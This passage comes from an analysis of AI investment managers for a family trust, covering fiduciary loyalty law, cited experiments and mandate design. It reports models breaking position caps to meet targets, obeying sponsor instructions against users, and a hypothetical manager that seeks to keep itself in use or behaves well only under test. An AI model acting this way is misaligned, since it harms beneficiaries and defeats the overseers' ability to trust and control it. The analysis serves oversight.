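Here s₁ is the first fact's share of the influence, and k is the number of facts. FC equals 1 if a single fact has all the influence and 1/k if all the facts have equal influence. FC was 0.78 for the share of the portfolio that GPT-4o put into equities. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 percent of the weight, and income carried very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. When the models had to search the web first, their portfolios became more diversified, but three of the four also gave different clients more similar portfolios.

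Relying on one answer is a bigger problem because people answer inconsistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41 percent of households in a US survey gave a different answer to the risk question two years later. The researchers described 800 of these surveyed households to seven recent models, once with each household's first answer and once with its second, and kept every other fact the same. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the least on a repeated prompt, at 0.6 points, but the most when the risk answer changed, at 35.1 points. A tool could therefore pass DeepVest's consistency question and still give the same client very different advice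 on two different days. For the family trust, a 30-point change would move $3 million on the basis of one changed answer.

Some movement is reasonable, because a new answer does carry some information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from the theory of psychological tests. Let ρ be the correlation between people's first and second answers, and let R² be the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other known facts already predict. The weight that a new answer deserves is then

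λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, which makes λ about 0.33. An adviser should therefore treat a one-step change in the answer as about a third of a step in the person's real attitude. If the models had applied this discount, their swings would have been 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. This estimate assumes that a model's response when told the answer is very reliable shows how much attitude should affect advice by that model's own standard.

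Instructing the models to act in the client's best interest made little difference to the swings, but a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change. In the family trust, the trustee would answer the risk question for the beneficiary and would partly be guessing. Giving the manager dates and amounts, such as the cash needed for the house, would be safer than giving it a risk score.

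Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, reached a more favourable verdict. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, and simulated the lifetime outcomes of following GPT-5.2's replies. Most respondents would save more and invest more in diversified funds than they do now, as standard economic theory recommends. But the model often relied on round numbers and fixed rules, and its advice led to sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended a lower share of equities when the same request was labelled as coming from a woman.

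The spending advice improved with a more structured request, which set out the person's finances in detail, referred to life-cycle planning and asked the model to act in the user's best interest. Since the best-interest wording had so little effect in Bakshi and colleagues' test, the extra detail probably explains most of the improvement. A trustee can supply that detail, but the structured request did not make the model rebalance portfolios more actively.

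### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Evidence of disloyalty is harder to see in a portfolio, because a disloyal choice can look reasonable. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and pays $450 because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. The shopper gets the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. The company could arrange this in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message and the user usually cannot read. Developers generally train models to prioritize those instructions over the user's.

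Wu and colleagues tested how readily models follow such instructions in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (April 2026). When the system prompt gently favoured a sponsor, most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. They recommended it to 64.1 percent of users who appeared well off and 48.6 percent of those who appeared poor.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, running 100 trials on each. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the choice was between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and one on a comparable schedule at $500 to $700. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, with individual rates from 17 to 81 percent. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message. The table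 gives the percentage of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Addition to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0 | 0.0 |

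The most effective request asked the model for a comparison and told it to decide on price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well on the open models. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser, which comes closest to asking for loyalty, worked least well.

A price rule works for flights because two seats to Mumbai are much the same. It would also work for index funds that follow the same index. But the investments an active manager might pick differ in many ways, and no single measure shows which is best for the beneficiary. The rule is therefore least effective when the trustee depends most on the manager's judgment.

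Other results from the same experiments should concern a wealthy trust. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changed its recommendations with the size of the commission, but it did change them with the user's wealth. At a 1 percent commission, it recommended the sponsored flight in 15 percent of trials when the user had $500 and in 93 percent when the user had $200,000. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, and still did so 26 percent of the time when the system prompt told it to serve only the customer. An operator's promise that it has given such an instruction would therefore not be enough to show that the model is loyal. GPT-4o also brought up the sponsored flight in 79 of 100 trials in which the user had already chosen the other airline, and clearly disclosed the sponsorship in only 29 percent of those 79.

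The exact rates depend on which AI model classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues used GPT-4o, which gave a rate of 47 percent for the open models, while two other classifiers gave 65 and 71 percent. The request for a table reduced the rate to below 2 percent with all three classifiers. The sample left out the leading developers' newest models, which may resist sponsors better.

### Favouritism and rule-breaking without instructions

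A model may favour certain products even if nobody has told it to. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of recommendations from seven models for *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025). The amounts that the models recommended investing in each stock had an average Gini index of 0.95. The index is 0 if every stock receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one stock receives everything. Apple and Microsoft were among the favourites across the models, and prompts designed to remove the bias did not eliminate it.

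The Gini index overstates the problem, because even an index fund puts far more money into Apple than into a small company. A preference of this kind does not necessarily benefit the operator, so it is often a failure of care more than of loyalty. It can still become disloyal if the agent spends the user's money on values the user does not share. Riedl and Desai, for example, imagine an agent that pays more than necessary because the seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training.

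Models also break rules that keep them from meeting a target. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic tasks that limited what they could do. The models broke a rule in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of their actions. In the portfolio tasks with a cap on position size, no model exceeded the cap when the user openly asked it to. When the models only had a return target to meet, two exceeded the cap in 92 and 94 percent of cases, and two more in over 30 percent. In a longer test, some models that complied at first began to break rules as their targets rose.

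A trustee should test a manager by giving it a demanding target and looking at its trades. The trustee would learn very little by asking whether the manager would respect the limits, because all eight models would have passed that test.

Ling and colleagues also found large differences between models. GLM-5 broke a rule in 8.5 percent of its actions, the lowest overall rate, while most of the others did so in 24 to 29 percent. The developer's name is a poor guide to how well a model follows rules, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke explicit numerical limits in 3.5 percent of its actions and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 22.3 percent. A model with a good overall score can also do badly in one area. In the tasks about privacy, GLM-5 misused information in 41.7 percent of its actions.

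Many of the tasks concerned wages, credit or online platforms rather than investing, but even a low rate can matter. A manager that made 1,000 decisions a year and broke a limit in 3.5 percent of them would break a limit about 35 times a year.

### Training a manager to be loyal

One approach is to filter out bad candidates. Another is to build a manager that is motivated to serve the beneficiary. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a six-step procedure for designing or auditing such a system.

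The designer first establishes the context, which includes the purpose of the activity, the roles in it and the rules that apply. For the family trust, these come from trust law and the trust deed. The designer then identifies the principals, the people whose interests the system must serve. The principal here is the beneficiary, although the trustee instructs the manager and the operator runs it. Next, the designer assesses the principals' interests from their behaviour, their stated preferences, measures of their well-being or a legal standard. The prudent investor rule simplifies this step by treating a good return for the risk taken as the interest that counts. If there are several beneficiaries, the designer must also decide how to combine their interests. One may want income now while another will inherit the capital, and the law requires impartiality between them, though not equal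 treatment.

The procedure then turns to loyalty, which Benthall and Shekman handle with a "loyalty two-step". First, the designer must not build in any aim that conflicts with the principals' interests. Second, the designer adds rules specific to the context, such as duties to disclose possible conflicts and to keep the client's information confidential. The last step is care, which includes anticipating ways the system could fail. For example, a manager trained in calm markets may do badly in a crash, or it may find a way to raise its measured score without improving the portfolio.

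Benthall and Shekman say that following the procedure is at best necessary, and never sufficient, for complying with the law. Its weak point is the assessment of interests, because the objective a designer writes down only approximates what is good for the beneficiary. They cite research showing that a system optimising an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage. For example, an objective that covers return and risk but omits the house purchase might leave the beneficiary's money in assets that the trustee cannot sell in time. A more capable manager would not solve this, because it would pursue the same incomplete objective more effectively.

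Riedl and Desai propose adding loyalty to the principal as a training aim, with an exception for illegal acts. Developers usually train a model first to imitate good answers, then reinforce those of its own answers that a scoring system rates highly. The standard aims are for the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai point out that the agent that paid $450 could meet all three as developers usually understand them, since it followed the instructions and did no apparent harm. Training for loyalty would require examples in which the loyal choice is known. These are easy to write for two prices of the same item but much harder for investments that no human can evaluate.

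Ross and Lo treat the problem as unsolved in *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026). They propose a research agenda that includes ethical frameworks, software modules for compliance, and rules developed jointly with regulators.

Even with good examples, training may not carry over to new situations. The sponsorship experiments hint at this. In one, the system prompt told the models to promote paid study tools, and the user asked for help with a maths problem that the models could solve themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo promoted the tools in 58 of 100 trials and the newer GPT-4o in only 4. Maier and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have learned to refuse promotions of that kind. But when the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short and expensive loans, and the user was in financial distress, both models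 promoted the loans in all 100 trials. The experiment did not examine how OpenAI trained the models, so any explanation based on training is an inference from their behaviour.

An operator could therefore train its manager never to recommend sponsored flights, and the manager might still favour the operator's own funds. A trustee should ask what the training covered and test the manager on cases the operator has not seen.

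### What a trustee can infer from a passed test

A failed test is usually easier to interpret than a passed one. A trustee has a strong reason to reject a manager that exceeds a position limit in a realistic trial. If the manager stays within the limit, the trustee must still judge how far the result applies to real trading.

If a manager shows no disloyalty in n independent trials, its true rate of disloyalty could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The two OpenAI models recommended no sponsored flights in 200 trials after the request for a table, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent. At that rate, a manager making 1,000 trades a year would make about 15 disloyal ones. To bring the upper limit down to one disloyal trade a year, the trustee would need about 3,000 trials without disloyalty.

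The calculation also assumes that the manager will behave in real trading as it did in the tests. That is doubtful if the tests involve small sums and obvious sponsors, while the real account holds $10 million and the conflicts of interest are subtle. A very able manager might also recognize the tests and behave well only in them, in which case more trials of the same kind would not help.

The product may also change after the test. Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45 percent for GPT-4o, while the figures in the earlier study imply about 71 percent. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name. A passed test therefore applies to one version of the model, with one system prompt and one set of surrounding software, and the trustee needs to repeat it whenever the operator changes any of these.

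Tests are still worth running, because models differ so much that even a rough trial can eliminate the worst candidates. Tests also protect the trustee, because a court would judge the selection by the care taken in making it. A trustee who tested several managers, kept the results and rejected the managers that failed would have good evidence of having chosen carefully, even if the chosen manager later proved disloyal. The beneficiary would still have lost the money and would need a claim against the operator to recover it.

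## Setting the terms: the ban on self-dealing and the limits of the mandate

No test can guarantee that an AI manager will stay loyal, so the trustee needs terms that protect the beneficiary if it does not. The law provides some of these terms, and the trustee has to write the rest into the mandate. The most important legal term is the ban on self-dealing, which forbids a fiduciary from using its position to make a deal in which it has a personal interest.

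### Conflicts and profits

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee took over a child's lease after the landlord refused to renew it for the child, who could not make a binding promise to pay the rent. The judge, Lord King, did not say the trustee had committed fraud, and he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person in the world who could not have the lease. But he ruled against the trustee because, if trustees could keep leases that landlords would not renew for beneficiaries, few would manage to renew one for a beneficiary.

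English judges came to state the principle as two rules, both given by the House of Lords in *Bray v Ford* (1896). Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not enter a situation where personal interest and duty conflict. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must not profit from the role unless its terms allow it. A trustee who buys the trust's bonds for himself breaks the no-conflict rule, because as a buyer he wants a low price. A trustee who learns of a good investment through his role and buys it with his own money may break the no-profit rule even if the trust loses nothing. *Trustee's Duty of Loyalty*, a survey of English and Canadian cases, notes that the conflict in such a case may be only possible or theoretical.

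In the United States, section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code also covers self-dealing. Massachusetts' version, *Duty of loyalty*, makes a transaction voidable if the trustee enters into it "for the trustee's own personal account" or if a conflict of interest otherwise affects it. "Voidable" means that the beneficiary may cancel the deal or keep it, while the trustee remains bound. The deal stands if the trust deed authorised it, a court approved it, or the beneficiary consented or waited too long to sue.

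Under the no-further-inquiry rule, a beneficiary only has to prove that the trustee was on both sides of a deal. The trustee cannot defend the deal by showing that the price was fair or even that the trust made money. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) quotes an Ohio court's explanation from 1875 that judges cancel such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

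The code is more lenient when the trustee deals with a related party, such as a spouse, an agent or a company in which it has an interest. Boxx (2006), in *Distinguishing Trustees and Protecting Beneficiaries*, explains that the court then presumes the deal is voidable, but the trustee may rebut the presumption. Boxx thinks a cautious professional trustee would find this almost as unpleasant as the absolute rule. Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, considers it a serious weakening, because a bank that acts as trustee can self-deal through related companies.

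### The operator's duties as an agent

The operator is normally the trustee's agent, not a trustee, so its loyalty duties come mainly from agency law. Langbein describes agency law as having a rule comparable to trust law's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out these duties in sections 8.01 to 8.06.

| Section | What the agent must do | How it might arise with an AI manager |
|---|---|---|
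| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job | Every decision about the portfolio |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through the position | A fund company pays the operator each time the manager buys its fund |
| 8.03 | Not deal with the principal as an opposing party, or on behalf of one | The operator sells its own bonds to the trust |
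| 8.04 | Not compete with the principal or help its competitors | The operator bids for a property that the trust is trying to buy |
| 8.05 | Not use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or others | The operator buys shares just before the trust's large order raises the price |
| 8.06 | Obtain valid consent before doing anything that the other sections forbid | The trustee approves the purchase of one named fund |

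### Position and reasons

Courts adopted the strict rule partly because they doubted their own ability to discover the truth. Lord Eldon said in 1803 that "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most such cases. In New York in 1816, Chancellor Kent worried about fraud that the beneficiary could not prove.

The same difficulty would arise if the AI manager bought $400,000 of bonds for the family trust from the operator's own holdings. To judge the purchase, a court would have to compare the bonds with everything else the manager could have bought, and no human expert might be able to follow the manager's reasons for preferring them. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, the court would only need to know who sold the bonds, which the trading records should show. How hard that is to find out depends very little on how clever the manager is.

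The rule also means that an operator that wanted to sell the trust bad bonds would gain nothing from having its AI write a brilliant justification, because the court would not consider it.

Someone still has to discover the connection between the seller and the operator. A very able manager could make this harder by trading through intermediaries or arranging for a favour to be returned months later. But accountants routinely trace ownership and payments, while no profession can reconstruct a superhuman investor's judgment.

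### Langbein's case for a best-interest defence

Langbein argues that the strict rule has outlived its purpose. He would still have courts presume that a conflicted deal was improper, but would let the trustee defend it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

Langbein argues from the history of the English Court of Chancery, where judges settled the rule in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Lawyers there had to write out their questions before hearing any answers, could put them to a witness only once, and could not cross-examine anyone at a trial. Modern courts can order the parties to hand over documents, and lawyers can cross-examine witnesses in person. Trustees also now keep much better records and must tell beneficiaries more. Langbein therefore thinks the fear of concealment is largely out of date, though he concedes that good records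 will not reveal every irregularity and that amateur trustees keep worse records.

He also argues that conflicts are common and often harmless. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 crown will profit from supplying it, but patients don't conclude that dentists should be forbidden to sell crowns. Company law once had the same strict rule as trust law, but replaced it with one that regulates conflicts. Trust law now has many exceptions, including one that lets a bank deposit trust money with its own commercial branch. When a trustee asks a court to approve a conflicted deal in advance, the court already considers whether the deal is in the beneficiary's best interest.

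Langbein argues that the rule deters too much in some cases, including *Boardman v Phipps*, an English case from the 1960s. A trust owned a minority of the shares in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money and improved the business, which also raised the value of the trust's shares. The House of Lords still made the two men hand over their profit, minus an allowance for their work. A solicitor who knew of this decision might not try to improve the next badly run company, and the trust would miss out on the gain.

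Lawmakers have accepted Langbein's approach for powers of attorney. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as quoted by JD Supra, an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits.

### Leslie's defence of the strict rule

Leslie replies that beneficiaries, unlike shareholders, usually cannot leave, and that no analysts or large investors watch the trustee for them. They often cannot detect disloyalty themselves. A flat ban gives trustees a clear message, and Leslie thinks it also maintains a social norm of loyalty that settlors rely on. She believes Langbein exaggerates the number of good deals the rule prevents, because a trustee who finds one can ask the court or the beneficiaries for approval first. She also thinks he leaves out the bad deals that trustees would attempt if they could defend them afterwards.

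Langbein has a strong case for a human trustee who keeps good records. The case is weaker for an AI manager, because the best-interest defence he proposes depends on a court being able to judge the merits of a transaction. An AI manager may produce far better records than any Victorian trustee, including every price it consulted and a written reason for every trade. A court could learn from these records what the manager did, but not whether a wiser or more loyal manager would have done the same.

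Because Langbein puts the burden of proof on the fiduciary, his rule and Leslie's could often produce the same result. If no expert can tell whether the $400,000 bond purchase was prudent, the operator has not proved that it was, and the beneficiary may cancel it. Under Langbein's rule, however, a judge might accept a persuasive but wrong argument. A superhuman manager could be very good at producing such arguments, though that ability would not help the operator under Leslie's rule.

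Her rule has a drawback that also grows with the gap. An abler manager may find more deals that benefit both the operator and the trust, and the ban would prevent them. Requiring advance approval instead would not allow many of them, because the court would be no better able to judge a deal before it happened than afterwards.

The strict ban on self-dealing probably deprives the family trust of little, because the manager can choose from thousands of investments unconnected to the operator. A sensible exception would cover deals whose merits anyone can check. If the operator's own index fund followed the same index as the cheapest rival and charged less, the trustee could verify that without understanding anything about the manager. With that exception, the strict rule suits an AI manager better than it suits most of the human trustees for whom judges developed it.

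### The operator's interest in the algorithm

*Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* is a law review note on robo-advisers, online services that use algorithms to recommend or build portfolios. It argues that regulators should have worried less about the quality of the advice and more about loyalty, because a firm can program its existing conflicts of interest into the algorithm.

The SEC's case against three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab shows how this can work. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk. Schwab lent out the cash through its affiliated bank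 and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees.

The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The payment consisted of a $135 million civil penalty and about $52 million in repaid profit and interest. The profit was $45,907,541, according to NYU's record of the case.

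The operator of the family trust's manager could profit substantially from the same method. If the manager left 10 percent of the portfolio, or $1 million, at the operator's bank, and the bank earned 2 percentage points more on its loans than it paid the trust, the operator would make an extra $20,000 a year. The trustee would see only the agreed fee of $50,000.

Schwab defended the allocations by calling cash "a key component of any sound investment strategy". Some investors would agree, and it would be hard for a regulator to prove them wrong. The SEC did not need to, because Schwab's own analyses contradicted what it had told clients. An AI manager might learn to hold extra cash because the operator rewarded it for raising the firm's revenue, without anyone at the firm ever writing an analysis of the effect on clients.

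Under the strict rule, the beneficiary could cite the deposit itself as the breach, since the operator is on both sides of it. But the Uniform Trust Code makes an exception for deposits in a bank the trustee operates, if the terms are fair. Section 802(f) also removes the presumption of conflict when a trustee invests in a fund run by a related company, as long as the investment is prudent. The trustee may collect fees from both the trust and the fund if it tells the beneficiaries each year how the fund pays it. Leslie complains that settlors who want the old protection now have to write it into the trust deed. The trustee of the family trust should also write it into the mandate, by banning deposits with the operator's affiliates and purchases of their products.

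### Payments from other firms

Section 8.02 of the *Restatement* covers payments a fund company makes to the operator for recommending its products. The beneficiary would not have to show that the payment changed the manager's choice. That could be hard to show, because experiments on sponsored flights show that a paid recommendation can look natural. The payment should appear in the operator's accounts, where an auditor can look for it.

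The rule works less well if the money goes to the developer. Suppose a fund company pays the developer to train its model on flattering descriptions of the company's funds, and the operator then buys access to the model without knowing about the payment. The developer may owe the trust no duty of loyalty, and the operator, which does owe one, has received nothing. The trustee can partly close this gap by having the operator promise in the contract that neither it nor the developer takes such payments, and agree to repay the trust if the promise is false.

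### One manager for clients with opposed interests

A human adviser knows there is a conflict of interest when two clients want to trade with each other. An AI manager may run thousands of accounts, and its clients' interests will conflict many times a day.

The existing rules cover the simplest case, in which the manager sells one client's bonds to another. The operator is then acting for both sides, and section 8.06 requires it to tell both clients so, disclose the facts that would affect their judgment and deal fairly with each. A trustee can also ban such trades, since the trust can buy its bonds elsewhere.

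The order in which clients trade is harder to police. Suppose the manager decides that a share is overpriced and sells it for all of its clients. The early sales push the price down from $50 to $49.50. If the trust sells its 20,000 shares last, it receives $10,000 less than if it had sold first. The trust sold to strangers at the market price, so the beneficiary has no conflicted transaction to cancel. It would be disloyal if the operator's largest clients always went first, but the beneficiary would need the records of many trades to prove it. A better term would require the manager to combine its clients' orders and give everyone the average price, because an auditor can check this from the records.

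Two operators may also use the same underlying model for clients on opposite sides of a trade. Each operator has only one client and no conflict of its own. If the two copies of the model tended to bargain less hard against each other, the no-conflict rule would not apply, because no fiduciary would be on both sides.

### Aims acquired in training

An AI manager may pursue something that nobody asked for. In a hypothetical case, training leaves it with a tendency to keep itself in use, so it favours complicated positions that the trustee would be afraid to hand to anyone else. The ban on self-dealing would not cover this, because the trust would be dealing with unrelated sellers at market prices and nobody would be paying the operator to choose them. The operator would keep its fee for longer, but every manager has that interest, and it does not amount to self-dealing.

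The general duty in section 8.01 would still apply to the operator. But to prove a breach, the beneficiary would have to show why the manager chose those positions, and the no-further-inquiry rule is valuable because it makes that proof unnecessary. Galoob and Leib argue that loyalty depends on how a fiduciary deliberates. This manager is plainly disloyal on their view, but a court that accepted it would still need some way to examine the manager's deliberation.

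Developers could try to prevent the problem earlier, during training. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find that value alignment, the training developers use to make models behave acceptably, currently omits the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add them. That might reduce the number of disloyal managers, but the beneficiary of an existing trust would still have no transaction to cancel.

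The ban on self-dealing works best against the kinds of disloyalty that human fiduciaries have long practised. It covers an operator that sells to the trust or takes money from a supplier, unless an exception applies. It mostly misses unfair treatment spread across many clients, and it does not cover an AI's pursuit of aims that benefit no person or firm.

### Consent to a conflict nobody can follow

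A conflicted deal can go ahead if the right party consents. Under section 8.06, the operator needs the consent of its principal, the trustee. The trustee's decision to consent must be prudent and loyal, because it is made on behalf of the trust. If the conflict is the trustee's own, the beneficiary or a court must approve the deal. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the beneficiary's consent is invalid if she did not know her rights or the material facts.

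Courts have been strict about what counts as disclosure. In *In re Anneke* (1949), which Leslie describes, a trust company spent more than twenty years buying bonds slightly below face value through its bond department and selling them to the trust at face value. The trust deed allowed the department its usual profits, the company sent out reports every six months, and the settlor's agent approved many of the purchases. The Minnesota Supreme Court still made the company pay for the losses, because the deed had not authorised self-dealing in unmistakable language and the reports had not made it clear that the trustee in effect owned the differently named firm selling the bonds.

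An operator could easily meet that standard for some facts. It could tell the trustee in one sentence that it earns $20,000 a year when the manager leaves $1 million in its bank, and any adult could understand. But the trustee also needs to know how much the arrangement changes the manager's decisions, and perhaps nobody can say. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of investment advisers' duties, when a conflict is too complex for disclosure to give the client a real choice, the adviser should eliminate it or reduce it until disclosure and informed consent become possible.

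General consent given in advance is even less reliable. Leslie cites Melvin Eisenberg's argument that people cannot foresee all the situations a general waiver of loyalty would cover. People also judge the future of a relationship by how well it is going when they sign. A manager that is patient and pleasant to talk to could make this mistake more likely.

Substituting a more expert decision-maker helps only in some cases. The State of Maine's *Duty of loyalty* (2023) lets a court appoint a special fiduciary to decide whether a trust should enter a conflicted transaction. This is useful if the beneficiary is eight years old or the trustee has a stake in the decision. It doesn't solve the problem of an AI manager being more capable than the humans who judge its decisions, because the special fiduciary is also less capable than the AI.

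Consent is meaningful when the person giving it can limit the harm without following the manager's reasoning. The trustee could reasonably let the manager buy up to $200,000 of the operator's index fund at the published price, as long as the fund's fee stays below a named rival's. The trustee should not let the manager "invest in affiliated products where appropriate", because only the manager would know what was appropriate.

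Leslie suggests a test for a different kind of waiver, in which a settlor excuses a professional trustee from liability for carelessness. Courts could enforce a broad waiver only if the trustee had quoted one price with it and another without. A trustee could likewise ask an operator for quotes with and without the right to use affiliated products. If the quote without that right were $15,000 a year higher, the trustee would have a rough idea of what the conflict was worth to the operator.

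### The withdrawn SEC proposal

The SEC's July 2023 proposal relied much less on consent. It would have required brokers and advisers to examine the predictive technology they use with investors and to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm first. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The proposal did not exempt models that were too complex to explain.

Brokers and advisers objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with several others, and said that any future rule would start with a new proposal.

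The rule's withdrawal left in place advisers' duty of loyalty, which they can usually satisfy through disclosure and informed consent. The rule would have helped most with conflicts like Schwab's, in which the firm profits from what the algorithm does. It would have done little about aims an AI acquires in training, because it covered only technology that took account of the interests of the firm or its staff. A trustee can get much of the same protection by contract if the operator agrees to remove conflicts rather than just disclose them.

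### Four limits for the mandate

Since the ban on self-dealing leaves gaps, the mandate should limit how much damage a disloyal manager can do for any reason.

The most important limit is separate custody. An independent bank or broker holds the trust's money and securities in the trust's name, and the manager may trade them but cannot withdraw them. Bernard Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself, which allowed it to send statements listing trades that never happened. With a separate custodian, the trustee receives a record of the trades from someone other than the operator.

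The mandate then lists the permitted assets. For the family trust, the list might include publicly priced shares and bonds and a few outside funds. It might exclude options, borrowing, private companies and anything issued or sold by the operator, the developer or their affiliates. Public prices make it harder for the manager to overpay a friendly seller, and they let the trustee value the portfolio without asking the manager.

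Position limits restrict how much of the portfolio can depend on one decision. A 5 percent limit would cap the family trust's investment in any one company at $500,000 at the time of purchase. It would not prevent a series of small losses. If the manager traded $20 million of securities a year at prices 0.2 percent worse than it could have found, the trust would lose $40,000 a year even if the manager stayed within the limit. The trustee may therefore also want to limit total trading. Tight limits also shorten the time needed to detect a loss.

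Lastly, the trustee needs the right to stop the manager at any time, without giving a reason or paying a penalty. The custodian should carry out the order by refusing new trades from the manager. The mandate should name someone to take over the portfolio, because investments can keep losing value after the manager stops trading. The need for a successor is another reason to prefer assets that an ordinary adviser can understand and sell.

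Writing the limits into the AI's instructions is not enough, since some of the models that Ling and colleagues tested broke position caps to reach a return target. Desai and Riedl emphasise that AI agents act through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests, and that the firm receiving the requests can control what the agents do. For example, a broker's system can reject every order for options, whatever the manager's reasons. A very able manager might still look for permitted trades that have the same effect as forbidden ones, so the trustee should prefer a short list of permitted trades to a long list of forbidden ones.

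### What narrower limits cost

Economists use the term "optimal delegation" for the problem of deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Bengt Holmström began studying it formally in the 1970s. In the basic model, the owner cannot pay the agent according to the result and can only decide which actions to permit.

Suppose the trustee must decide how much of the portfolio the manager may put into shares. The best proportion, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and only the manager knows it. The manager is biased and prefers θ + b, perhaps because the operator earns more on shares than on bonds. The trustee sets a maximum, c, and measures the harm from a wrong choice by the square of the error. The expected loss is

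L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

The first term covers the cases in which the manager can exceed the best proportion by b, and the second covers the cases in which the maximum prevents it from doing so. The loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, as long as b is no greater than a half.

If the manager's bias is 20 percentage points, the best maximum is therefore 80 percent in shares. The typical error, measured as the square root of the expected loss, is then about 17 points, compared with 20 points with no maximum and 29 points if the trustee ignored the manager and always held 50 percent in shares. A moderately disloyal manager can thus do better than a fixed allocation, and a maximum reduces the error further. If the bias rises to 50 points, the best maximum falls to 50 percent. The manager then chooses 50 percent every time, so the trustee pays for skill that the mandate prevents the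 manager from using.

A real trustee does not know the manager's bias, so b in the formula for the best maximum becomes the square root of the average of b². If there is a 10 percent chance that the manager has a 50-point bias and a 90 percent chance that it has none, the maximum should be about 84 percent. If the two are equally likely, it should be about 65 percent. The limit also applies to a loyal manager, so the beneficiary loses some good decisions even if the suspicion was wrong.

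A manager's greater ability has two opposing effects on how tightly the trustee should limit it. The more the manager knows about θ relative to the trustee, the more freedom is justified, provided that its bias stays the same. But a wider gap in knowledge also makes the bias harder for the trustee to estimate, and tighter limits are justified when the trustee can't rule out a large bias. In the model, which effect is stronger depends on how much evidence of loyalty the trustee can obtain.

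Suppose a manager with a wide mandate could beat the index fund by $200,000 a year if it were perfectly faithful. After the $110,000 of fees and agency costs in the earlier example, the trust would keep $90,000. Now suppose a narrow mandate halves the gain to $100,000, but also reduces monitoring costs from $20,000 to $10,000 and residual loss from $30,000 to $5,000. Total costs would fall to $75,000 and the trust would keep $25,000, so the wide mandate looks much better.

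That comparison depends on the figure for residual loss, which the trustee cannot observe. If the wide mandate's true residual loss were $95,000 instead of $30,000, the two mandates would be equally good, and above that the narrow one would be better. The extra $65,000 is 0.65 percent of the trust a year, and the trustee could easily miss it if it were spread across slightly worse prices and slightly odd choices.

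A trustee who cannot tell which figure is right could start with narrow limits and relax them as the manager builds up a record. This would expose a manager that is careless or openly biased, but not one that behaved well to win a wider mandate. The trustee should therefore never relax the limits so far that the trust could not survive the trustee misjudging the manager. The trustee should always keep custody separate and retain the right to stop the manager, because these safeguards take away almost none of a loyal manager's ability to use its skill.

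## Judging care when nobody can follow the reasoning

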